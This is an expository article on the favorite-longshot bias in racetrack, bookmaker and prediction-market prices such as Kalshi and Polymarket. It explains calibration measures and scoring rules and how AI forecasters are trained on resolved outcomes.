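# What betting market biases teach about training AI forecasters on resolved outcomes

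## Betting prices, calibration and training on resolved outcomes

A betting market lets people stake money on an uncertain event, such as a horse race, an election or next month's inflation figure. The terms of each bet imply a probability, and people who bet on wrong probabilities lose money over time. Economists have long used these markets to study how well prices reflect what people know. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008) say in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* that betting markets suit this research because everyone sees the outcome at a time fixed in advance and the betting does not change it.

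Those properties also make past events useful for training artificial intelligence. An outcome-trained forecaster is an AI model that states probabilities and is rewarded or penalized based on how they compare with resolved outcomes. A resolved outcome is the recorded yes or no answer to a question once the event has been decided. A wrong probability worsens the model's score, much as it loses a bettor money.

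### How odds and prices imply probabilities

A parimutuel market, the usual system at American racetracks, is a betting pool. The operator collects all the stakes, keeps a percentage (the track take) and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026), a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% take, which leaves $900 to pay out. Each dollar bet on the winning horse returns $2 if bettors staked a total of $450 on it, and $1.50 if they staked $600.

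These odds follow from how bettors divide their money; nobody sets them. The probability they imply is the horse's share of the pool, 45% in the first case and 60% in the second. To recover the share from the odds, divide one minus the take by the payout per dollar, which in the first case gives 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. Every bettor pays the take, but it cancels out of the implied probability. No rule makes the horse's share of the money equal its real chance of winning.

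A bookmaker quotes fixed odds and takes the other side of every bet. Decimal odds of D mean that a winning $1 stake returns $D, stake included, so a bettor breaks even by winning a fraction 1/D of the time. That fraction is a first estimate of the probability, but it is too high because bookmakers lower the odds to leave themselves a margin. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a soccer match in January 2026 for which the bookmaker Paddy Power offered 2.625 on Tottenham, 3.4 on a draw and 2.5 on Aston Villa. The inverses are 0.381, 0.294 and 0.400, and their sum, called the overround, is 1.075. The probabilities of the three outcomes must add up to 1, so the standard correction divides each inverse by the overround, which gives 35.4%, 27.4% and 37.2%. The bookmaker's expected margin is one minus the inverse of the overround, here 7%.

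This correction is right only if the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome. *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) examines what happens when the margin is larger on unlikely winners. Suppose a tennis player has an 80% chance of winning, and the bookmaker keeps 2% of the money bet on that player but 15% of the money bet on the opponent. The odds are then 1.225 and 4.25, and the overround is 1.052. Dividing by the overround gives probabilities of 77.6% and 22.4%. These add up to 100%, but each is off by 2.4 percentage points because the division does not remove the bias in the odds.

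A betting exchange matches customers who disagree and takes no side itself. On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Contracts trade at whole cents from 1 to 99, and a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% probability. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes Kalshi's market on US inflation for April 2025 as it stood six days before the announcement. The market was an event group, which is a set of related yes/no questions about one event, and it had a question for each of several inflation figures. Yes on "above 0.3%" cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents.

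Buying both Yes at 32 cents and No at 72 cents would have meant paying $1.04 for a certain $1. The extra 4 cents came from the gap between the prices for buying and selling Yes, and did not go to Kalshi. Buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28, so traders could buy Yes at 32 or sell it at 28. The midpoint, 30 cents, gives a reasonable estimate of the probability, 30%. The trader who posts an offer is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. Takers get their bet immediately but at a worse price than makers, whose offers may never be matched.

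Kalshi charges a separate fee. Until April 2025 only takers paid it, at 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. On a 32-cent contract the fee was about 1.5 cents, so the buyer had to win 33.5% of the time to break even. Betfair, a British exchange that quotes decimal odds, typically charges about 2% of winnings. For a soccer match between England and Serbia, Whelan (2026), in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, puts the overround at 1.008 before this commission and 1.016 after it. These charges are small enough that an exchange price needs little correction to be read as a probability.

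### The favorite-longshot bias

A probability correctly extracted from a price can still be a bad forecast. The best-known error is the favorite-longshot bias, in which the market prices unlikely outcomes too high and likely outcomes too low, so bets on longshots return less than bets on favorites. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit the psychologist Richard Griffith with first documenting the bias, in a 1949 study of horse races.

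Bürgi and colleagues illustrate the bias with a contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time. Someone who buys a hundred such contracts spends $5 and gets back $3 on average, a 40% loss before fees. Traders who buy No at 95 cents win 97% of the time and gain about 2%. The price is off by two percentage points for both sides, but two points is a much larger share of 5 cents than of 95. The same bias can therefore look large in a table of bettors' returns and small on a chart of probabilities.

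### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. It is a property of many forecasts together. As the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will not happen, so one surprise does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated.

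A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing which contracts are more likely to resolve yes. Of the Kalshi contracts in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), 38.1% resolved yes, so a forecaster who stated 38.1% for every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated.

A reliability curve shows how well calibrated a set of forecasts is. An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. With favorite-longshot bias, the points fall below the diagonal at the low end, where events happen less often than forecast, and above it at the high end.

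Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average distance between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |f_k − p_k|

Here n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total, f_k is the observed frequency and p_k is the average forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a hundred events, of which 5 happen, and 90% to another hundred, of which 95 happen. The ECE is 0.05. It would also be 0.05 if 15 of the first hundred and 85 of the second had happened, although the errors would be in the opposite direction. ECE ignores the sign of the errors, so it cannot identify a favorite-longshot bias.

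The recalibration slope keeps the direction. It comes from a regression on the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(true probability) = a + b · logit(forecast)

When a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that the forecasts need no stretching or shrinking. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, as in the favorite-longshot bias. A slope below 1 means that they are too close to 0% or 100%. Le and many others call the first underconfidence and the second overconfidence.

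One of Le's estimates serves for a conversion by hand. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before resolution, the slope is 1.83. Take a contract at 70 cents and assume that a is zero:

- The odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.333, and their logarithm is 0.847.
- Multiplying by the slope gives 0.847 × 1.83 = 1.551.
- Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 4.714, and 4.714 / 5.714 = 0.825.

So contracts priced at 70 cents would win about 82.5% of the time. In the last hour of Kalshi's weather markets, Le finds a slope of 0.69. By the same calculation, contracts priced at 70 cents there would win 64% of the time. The 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time corresponds to a slope of about 1.18.

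The condition on a matters because forecasts can be too high across the whole scale even when b is 1. If a is −0.4, for example, a forecast of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 40%, and forecasts for longshots and favorites are too high as well. The slope also depends on which prices enter the regression. Le sensibly leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, because a one-cent step near the ends of the scale makes a large jump in the logit. But this excludes the longest shots, and prices near the ends are common. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, about two-thirds of all contract prices are at most 10 cents or at least 90.

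### Two scores

Calibration measures need many forecasts, whereas training needs a number for each one. Write p for the forecast and y for the resolved outcome, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The two scores in common use are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

Lower Brier scores and higher log scores (closer to zero) are better. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

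| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The main practical difference, shown in the bottom row, is that the log penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

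Published Brier scores are not always on the same scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the formula above, under which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for forecasting models, adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and the same forecaster scores 0.5 on a yes/no question.

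### How an outcome-trained forecaster is made

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 forecasting questions. They generate each yes/no question from news articles published up to a cutoff date, and it concerns an event due to be decided later. The event is already past by the time of training, but it falls after the end of the model's original training data. The model receives only material dated up to the cutoff, reasons in writing and ends with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. A second model determines the outcome from later news without seeing the forecast, and the forecast's log score becomes the reward. The model answers each question four times, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

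Suppose the four answers are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81, so the update favors 60% and 80%. If the event had not happened, the update would have favored 20% and 40%. Each question pushes the model toward either 0% or 100%, so the model can learn to give a well-calibrated 60% only from the combined effect of many similar questions.

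Other developers follow the same sequence with different components. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic describe training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. They gathered the research for each question beforehand and had the model attempt each question eight times. They based the reward on the Brier score because training was less stable with the log score. *AlphaBet* (2026) and *FutureWorld* (2026) also use Brier rewards, and *FutureWorld* continues training from day to day on the outcomes of live events.

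Such training can remove a good deal of calibration error. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Turtel and colleagues' model from 0.218 to 0.104. The remaining error is still sizable, and ECE doesn't show whether the forecasts are too close to 50% or too extreme.

Betting losses and training scores penalize the same error by very different amounts. A bettor who pays 5 cents for a 3% chance of winning a dollar loses 40% of the stake on average. A model that states 5% for the same events has an expected Brier score of 0.0295, and stating 3% would have improved it only to 0.0291. Bettors also choose which bets to make, and prices reflect fees and market rules as well as bettors' beliefs, whereas a model in training answers every question and pays no fee. Betting prices have stayed biased through more than seventy years of losses.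 Would errors that persist despite monetary losses also persist when a model is trained on scores?

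## Evidence from racetracks and bookmakers since 1949

The first measurements come from parimutuel racing in the United States. *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) compared the odds on horses with how often they won. The data covered every horse in 519 races from the spring 1947 meetings at Churchill Downs, Belmont and Hialeah, plus horses at selected odds in another 867 races that August.

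Griffith grouped the horses by odds, expressed as the payout per dollar staked, and multiplied the number of winners in each group by those odds. Ignoring the track's cut, the product equals the number of horses in the group if the odds are right. For example, 10 of every 100 horses at odds of 10 should win. If only seven do, the product is 70, and bettors have overestimated the group's chances.

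Before any correction, the product fell short at all odds because the tracks kept about 13% of the money. Griffith corrected for this and for the rounding down of payouts, and found that favorites won more often than their odds implied and longshots less often. The error changed direction at odds of 6.1, a probability of about 16%. Griffith repeated the work on all the races of August 1934, assuming that bettors had much less money then than in 1947, and the error changed direction at 18%.

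The crossover is far below 50% because the average race had nine horses, so a 16% chance was already better than average. A horse priced at 30% was underpriced in Griffith's data, but a recalibration with a slope above 1 and an intercept (a) near zero would make it overpriced. A regression that pools horses from large fields therefore needs a positive intercept as well as a slope above 1.

Griffith also emphasized that the odds reflected the horses' chances correctly on average. The bias was a small, systematic departure from that.

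### The return curve

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses data on all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001, where a start is one horse running in one race. At odds of 100/1, a winning $1 bet earns a profit of $100. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked. Bets on randomly chosen horses lost 23%, and betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%.

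Most of the decline in returns comes at odds longer than 9/1. Between 4/1 and 9/1, returns are roughly constant at about −18%. Measuring returns on longshots takes a very large sample because so few of them win. For example, a thousand $1 bets at 100/1 return −80% with two winners, −60% with four, and −39% with six.

The curve is similar in 380,000 starts in Britain and 2.7 million in Australia. The betting pool determines the odds in the United States, while bookmakers set them in Britain and compete with a state-run pool in Australia. The bias therefore does not depend on parimutuel rules, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that it is often larger where bookmakers dominate. Snowberg and Wolfers also plotted the returns from five earlier studies, beginning with Griffith's, and found that the curve had been stable for about fifty years.

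### Large losses from small errors

The 61% loss, like the 40% loss on the 5-cent contract, comes from a small error in probability. If the track takes 17% of the pool, a horse at 100/1 has 0.83 / 101 = 0.82% of the money bet on the race. If bets on such horses lose 61%, the horses win 0.39 / 101 = 0.39% of the time. Bettors have overestimated the horses' chances by a factor of two, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points.

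For favorites, the error is larger in percentage points but small relative to the chance of winning. *Parallax and Tax* (2019), another study of parimutuel racing, puts the average return on horses at even money (1/1) at 85 cents per dollar. With the same 17% take, such a horse has 41.5% of the pool and wins 42.5% of the time. The difference of one percentage point is more than twice the longshot's error.

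The same example shows why bettors who knew about the bias could rarely profit from it. An even-money horse must win 50% of the time for its backers to break even. The pool's odds would have to understate its chance by 8.5 points for that to happen, but the actual error is about one point, so betting on favorites only reduced bettors' losses.

Richard Thaler and William Ziemba suggested in 1988 that bets on the most extreme favorites made money on average. Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in their American, British or Australian data.

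Three studies published between 1956 and 1982 reported that returns on moderate longshots fell in the last race of the day. Later writers attributed this to bettors choosing longer odds to win their money back, since most are losing by then. When Snowberg and Wolfers plotted the last race separately, its returns differed slightly from those of other races, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier studies had small samples. An effect may have existed in those years, but it is not detectable in the much larger modern data, where the favorite-longshot bias is clear.

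### Soccer and tennis

Bookmakers' odds on other sports show the bias in more recent data. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, studied 84,230 European league matches played between 2011 and 2022. They sorted all bets on a home win, an away win or a draw into ten equal groups by implied probability, after the standard overround correction. Bets in the least likely group, with an average probability of 14%, lost 17% of the money staked, while those in the most likely group, at 63%, lost 2%. In their data on 58,112 professional tennis matches, the corresponding losses were 23% and 3%.

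In the soccer data, the overround implied an average payout of 93.5 cents per dollar, but bets on the least likely group paid only 83 cents. That group therefore won about 12.4% of the time (14% × 0.83 / 0.935), compared with the 14% its odds implied. The same calculation gives the most likely group a win rate of about 66% instead of 63%. A line through these two points on the logit scale has a slope of about 1.11 and an intercept near zero. This bias is much weaker than the one in political contracts on Kalshi, for which Le estimates a slope of 1.83.

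Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, find a bias of similar size by a different method. They raise the inverse odds for each match to a power, rescale the results to sum to 1, and find the power that best fits the outcomes of 90,014 soccer matches. A power of 1 means no bias, and a power above 1 means a favorite-longshot bias. For an event with two outcomes, the power equals the recalibration slope. Their estimates for five bookmakers range from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. Both studies use the same public archive of odds, so their agreement is a check on the methods, not independent evidence.

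Goto and colleagues also show that such a bias affects a score very little. Their conversion method, which allows for the bias, improved the average log score at all five bookmakers compared with dividing by the overround. The gain was about 0.0013 at Interwetten and 0.0002 at Pinnacle, on a score of about −1.00.

The bias also varies within a single sport. Goto and colleagues found that methods that correct for it predict too few draws, which suggests the bias is weaker for draws than for wins. Hegarty and Whelan likewise found that bets on draws paid about 2.5 cents per dollar more than bets on home wins of similar probability.

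A larger contrast appears in Asian handicap betting, which deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling the bets. With a handicap of 1.5, for instance, a bet on the stronger team pays only if it wins by at least two goals. Hegarty and Whelan compared the two kinds of bet on the same matches:

| Type of bet | Loss at about 26% probability | Loss at about 48% probability |
|---|---|---|
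| Home win, away win or draw | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Asian handicap | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The handicap odds show no favorite-longshot bias and perhaps a slight reversal. Handicap betting is dominated by specialists such as Pinnacle, which accept small margins and take bets from well-informed customers. Traditional bookmakers dominate the other market. They charge higher margins and restrict customers who keep winning, and those restrictions also make it harder to profit from mispriced odds.

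Competition has not removed the bias from the traditional market. The average loss on all soccer bets fell from 9.2% in the 2011/12 season to 7.5% in 2021/22, but in every season it exceeded the loss implied by the overround, as happens when margins are larger on longshots. The lecture slides *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) extend the soccer and tennis data to 2025, covering more than 700,000 bets, and still show a clear bias. They also show it in horse racing, golf, ice hockey and American football.

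Even so, the odds remain good forecasts. Whelan compared them with Elo ratings, which raise or lower a team's estimated strength after each result. Probabilities from the odds explained about 12% of the variation in soccer results, against 9% for the ratings. Adding the ratings to the odds barely improved the forecasts.

### Exceptions and reversals

The best-known exception is horse racing in Hong Kong. *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly* (Busche and Hall, 1988) applied the methods of earlier American studies to 2,653 races there and did not find the usual preference for longshots. Busche reported the same result in 1994 for another 2,690 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan.

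These samples are small compared with the American data and provide little evidence about horses at 100/1. But three samples are unlikely to agree by chance, and Schnytzer and Luppi, in *Painful Regret and Elation at the Trac*, also report a complete absence of the bias in Hong Kong. Busche and Hall note that bettors there stake far more money on each race than bettors in North America. That may be part of the reason, although Hong Kong racing could also differ in other ways.

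Baseball seemed to reverse the bias, with bets on underdogs returning more than bets on favorites. Linda and Bill Woodland reported this in 1994 and found that, as with the usual bias, commissions were large enough to prevent a profit. In *The Reverse Favourite-longshot Bias and Market Efficiency in Major League Baseball* (2003), they added the seasons from 1990 to 1999 and found a reversal of almost identical strength, which they thought was permanent. Whelan finds no favorite-longshot bias in recent US bookmakers' odds for either baseball or professional basketball. This is consistent with the Woodlands' finding that baseball is an exception, but it does not establish that the reversal has lasted.

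In *Are sports bettors biased toward longshots, favorites, or both?*, Newall and Cortis (2021) review the literature and propose a pattern behind these conflicting results. They find that bettors often overvalue favorites in markets with two possible outcomes and tend to overvalue longshots in markets with more. They suggest that the average bettor has both tendencies, but that any one market offers too narrow a range of odds to reveal more than one of them. Baseball and horse racing fit this account, but tennis does not, because a match has only two outcomes and bets on longshots lose even more heavily than they do in soccer.

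Some of the disagreement may come from the statistical tests. In *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting*, Hegarty and Whelan (2024) examine two common regressions, one of outcomes on probabilities that add up to 1 and the other of outcomes on raw inverse odds. Using tennis and soccer data and simulations, they show that the first is reliable but the second is biased against finding a favorite-longshot bias, so studies that use it can miss one that is present.

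## Evidence from modern prediction markets

Prediction markets let people trade contracts on elections, economic figures, the weather and much else, so they can show whether the favorite-longshot bias extends beyond racing and sports. Research on two early exchanges gave different answers. Berg and Rietz (2019), in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, report no longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an election exchange founded in 1988. They found that prices were efficient shortly before resolution, with some signs of the opposite error, prices that were too extreme, at intermediate horizons.

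On Intrade, a larger exchange that has since closed, prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry and most biased more than 100 days before it. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) attributes this pattern to traders' reluctance to tie up money for long periods. The paper covers 1,787 contracts, nearly all of which traded for a month or more. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. A line through these two points on the logit scale has a slope of about 1.32. For political contracts, the frequencies were 10.9% and 92.8%, a slope of about 1.68.

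### Kalshi: large losses on cheap contracts

Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts in 12,403 event groups, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price before each contract closed and, where they could, the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Every trade has a Yes buyer and a No buyer, so these prices gave them 313,972 purchases to compare with outcomes.

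Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average. Contracts above 50 cents made small gains, which were statistically significant above 70 cents. Before fees, traders as a group broke even, but the average return on all contracts was −20% because this average counts every contract equally, whatever its price. For example, if a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average, while buyers of the opposing 95-cent contract gain about 2%. The two returns average −19%, even though one side's average loss of 2 cents per contract equals the other side's gain.

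After fees, makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%. Both did worse on cheap contracts than on expensive ones. Part of the gap arises because takers bought more of the cheap contracts. They bought 56.5% of those priced at 10 cents or less, while makers bought the same share of those priced at 90 cents or more. Makers who paid at least 50 cents for a contract earned 2.6% on average. Bürgi and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which takers hold more extreme beliefs than makers.

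They also estimated how the profit on a Yes contract changes with its price. If prices were unbiased, the expected profit before fees would be zero at every price. On Kalshi it was −1.74 cents plus 0.034 cents for each cent of price. By this estimate, a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%. The recalibration slope between those points is about 1.13, close to the 1.11 for European soccer odds. Kalshi's longshots lose far more than soccer's because they are much cheaper, whereas the least likely soccer bets had an average probability of 14%.

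Heavy trading did not remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into fifths by the amount of money traded. The price coefficient was 0.034 for the whole sample, 0.045 for the least traded fifth and 0.032 for the most traded fifth, and it did not decline steadily in between. The bias was no smaller in the contracts with the largest average trades, which had a coefficient of 0.043.

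The results by year are less regular:

| Year | Price coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| 2022 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 2023 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 2024 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 2025 (to April) | 0.021 | 0.011 |

Bürgi and colleagues see the last figure, which covers four months of 2025, as some evidence that the bias is weakening. But the coefficient was almost as low in 2022 and then doubled within two years, so the 2025 figure is weak evidence of a trend.

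The 2025 estimates also suggest that Yes contracts were too expensive at nearly every price. The constant that year was −1.85 cents, so the fitted line predicts a loss on Yes at every price below about 88 cents. This error corresponds to a negative intercept (a) in the recalibration equation. It differs from compression toward 50%, which would make Yes contracts above 50 cents too cheap. The same error appears in event groups where only one contract can win, such as the candidates for an Oscar, and the line for those groups predicts a loss on Yes at every price from 1 to 99 cents.

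*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) finds the same tendency in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, where traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly resolve No. A racetrack pool cannot overprice every horse, because the horses' shares of the money add up to 100%. On Kalshi, each question trades separately, so the Yes prices in an event group can add up to more than $1.

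### Polymarket: three averages of the same bets

The largest dataset comes from Polymarket, an exchange that records its trades on a blockchain. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For every purchase in a resolved market, they calculated the return before fees from holding the contract until the market resolved. They defined longshots as purchases below 10 cents and favorites as purchases at 90 cents or more. Longshots made up 18% of these purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent.

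They averaged the returns in three ways:

| What counts equally | Longshot return | 95% interval | Favorite return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Every event group | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

Favorites gained under all three methods, but longshots gained under some and lost under others. To see how this can happen, suppose every contract costs 5 cents, so a winner returns 20 times the stake. One hundred event groups have one contract each, and six of those contracts win, for a return of +20%. Another ten groups have 20 contracts each, and six of the 200 win, for a return of −40%. Bettors stake $10 on each contract in the single-contract groups and $50 on each contract in the 20-contract groups.

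| | Small groups | Large groups | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +20% | −40% | |
| Weight if event groups count equally | 100 | 10 | +14.5% |
| Weight if contracts count equally | 100 | 200 | −20% |
| Weight if dollars count equally | $1,000 | $10,000 | −34.5% |

Every row uses the same prices and outcomes. The sign flips because the large groups have worse returns and contain most of the contracts, but there are few of them.

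Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found both of these patterns on Polymarket. Weighting event groups equally, rather than contracts, raised the longshot return by 10.4 percentage points, almost entirely because event groups with many contracts had lower returns. Weighting the groups by the money spent on longshots then lowered it by 23.4 points, because bettors spent the most in groups with low returns.

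The 4.1% gain depends on the 23,000 event groups with two to five contracts, where longshots gained 47% on average. Without these groups, the average over event groups would be about −0.4%. About 198,000 of the 246,000 groups contain a single contract, and longshots in those groups lost 2.3%. Returns do not fall steadily as groups get larger, so the number of contracts is probably not itself the cause of the gain.

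Counting event groups equally does not always remove a bias. Page and Clemen drew ten transactions at random from each set of related Intrade contracts, so that a presidential election would not dominate the result, and they still found a clear bias. But they studied prices across the whole range, whereas the Polymarket gain concerns only purchases below 10 cents. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe raised the limit to 20 cents, longshots lost 8.9% with equal dollars, 14.9% with equal contracts and 4.9% with equal event groups.

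The loss per dollar is uncertain because the average longshot cost only 1.2 cents, and at such prices a few winners can change the total a lot. Without purchases at 2 cents or less, the loss is 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. This is better evidence of a bias than the headline figure of 19.3%.

The average over contracts has a narrow interval but is sensitive to which months the sample includes. Excluding contracts due to close in the last 90 days of the data changes the average from −6.3% to +30.7%. The interval accounts for chance in the outcomes but not for this sensitivity. The same exclusion changes the pooled loss only slightly, to 24.4%.

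Average returns and calibration errors can also have opposite signs. With contracts counted equally, purchases below 10 cents won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet they lost 6.3% on average. An error of half a percentage point in the win rate changes the return by 50 percentage points at a price of 1 cent, but by only about 6 at 8 cents. A small shortfall in wins among the cheapest contracts can therefore outweigh larger errors in the other direction among the rest.

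The largest calibration errors were in the middle of the price range, far from the longshots. Contracts bought at about 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at about 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. Compressing prices toward 50% produces this pattern, and a study of only the two ends of the price range would have missed it.

### Differences by subject and time

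Le estimated recalibration slopes from trades between 5 and 95 cents on both exchanges up to the end of 2025. The slopes for Kalshi vary widely with the subject and with the time left before the market closes:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
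| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices are compressed at almost every horizon. Sports prices are compressed when the event is more than a month away and come close to calibrated only in the last week. Weather prices start out compressed and become too extreme as the day approaches. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead, which agrees with the pattern on Intrade. Bürgi and colleagues find no such trend, but their prices go back only ten days.

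Part of the change with time arises because the mix of contracts changes. Many crypto and weather contracts exist for only a few hours or days, so trades made a month ahead concern different questions from those made in the last hour. Le checked this with 2,859 contracts that traded in all four of the periods compared. The political slopes were 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 from a day to a week ahead, 1.34 from a week to a month, and 1.63 beyond that. Political prices were therefore compressed in all four periods, and the compression clearly increased only beyond a month. The crypto and weather slopes became erratic in this sample.

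A subject's slope also depends on its mix of contracts. Political contracts had a slope of 0.93 between one and three hours before closing, which by itself would suggest that prices were slightly too extreme, but the slope varied widely among them. Contracts about the Trump administration, which made up 63% of those trades, had a slope of 1.08, and Electoral College contracts had a slope of 1.81. A small set about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that its cheaper contracts won more often than its expensive ones.

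The political results also depend on how much weight large trades get. The slopes in the table weight each trade by its number of contracts, and large political trades on Kalshi took place at more compressed prices than small ones. Counting each trade once lowers the political slope at two to seven days from 1.83 to about 1.29. With an intercept of zero, a 70-cent contract would then win about 75% of the time instead of 82.5%.

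Le also estimated how much of the variation among slopes is noise, using 216 combinations of subject, time and trade size. Thousands of trades may concern the same election, so one surprising result can shift a slope even when it is based on many trades. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger, and with those errors, about half of the variation was estimated to be noise. Subject, time and trade size explained 46% of the variation, with an interval from 31% to 62%.

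The subjects stay in the same order after this adjustment, but the differences between them shrink. Over Le's nine time periods, the political slopes in the pooled estimates average 0.38 more than the mean for the six subjects. The gap falls to 0.16 when the four trade-size classes are weighted equally, and to 0.11 after allowing for noise, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.15 that still excludes zero. A single estimate such as 1.83 deserves much less confidence than the general finding that political prices are compressed.

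The Polymarket data support the same reading. At the seven horizons that Le could measure reliably on Polymarket, the political slope averages 1.45, compared with 1.61 on Kalshi. The sports and crypto slopes on Polymarket both average 1.06. The two platforms match less well at individual horizons. More than a month ahead, the political slope is 1.08 on Polymarket and 1.73 on Kalshi.

Le could not compare weather on the two exchanges, but a small study of Polymarket offers a partial check. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 2,189 event groups on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. At that rate, an 85-cent contract would win about 75% of the time, compared with 77% under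 Le's slope of 0.69 for the last hour on Kalshi.

Longshots were overpriced by only about 0.9 points, and only a day or more before the temperature peak. Three to nine hours before the peak they were slightly underpriced, which also fits prices that are too extreme. The match with Kalshi is approximate, since Qiu and Qiu measure time to the temperature peak and Le measures it to the close of the market. In a later month that Qiu and Qiu held out for testing, bets against the favorites made money, but there were only 184 such bets, and the interval for the return runs from about 2% to 103%.

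### What "the market is biased" can mean

The three large studies' findings differ on which subjects have the strongest bias, even when they cover the same exchange. In the table below, the figures from Bürgi and colleagues are the rise in profit, in cents, for each additional 10 cents of price.

| Subject | Kalshi, profit rise (Bürgi and colleagues) | Kalshi, range of slopes (Le) | Polymarket longshots, equal contracts (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | Polymarket longshots, equal dollars (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) |
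|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.22 | 0.93–1.83 | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | 0.58 | 0.99–1.36 | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Weather | 0.31 | 0.69–1.37 | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Finance and economics | 0.32–0.34 | 0.82–1.42 | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.81–1.11 | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Sports | no separate figure | 0.90–1.74 | +2.4% | +18.1% |

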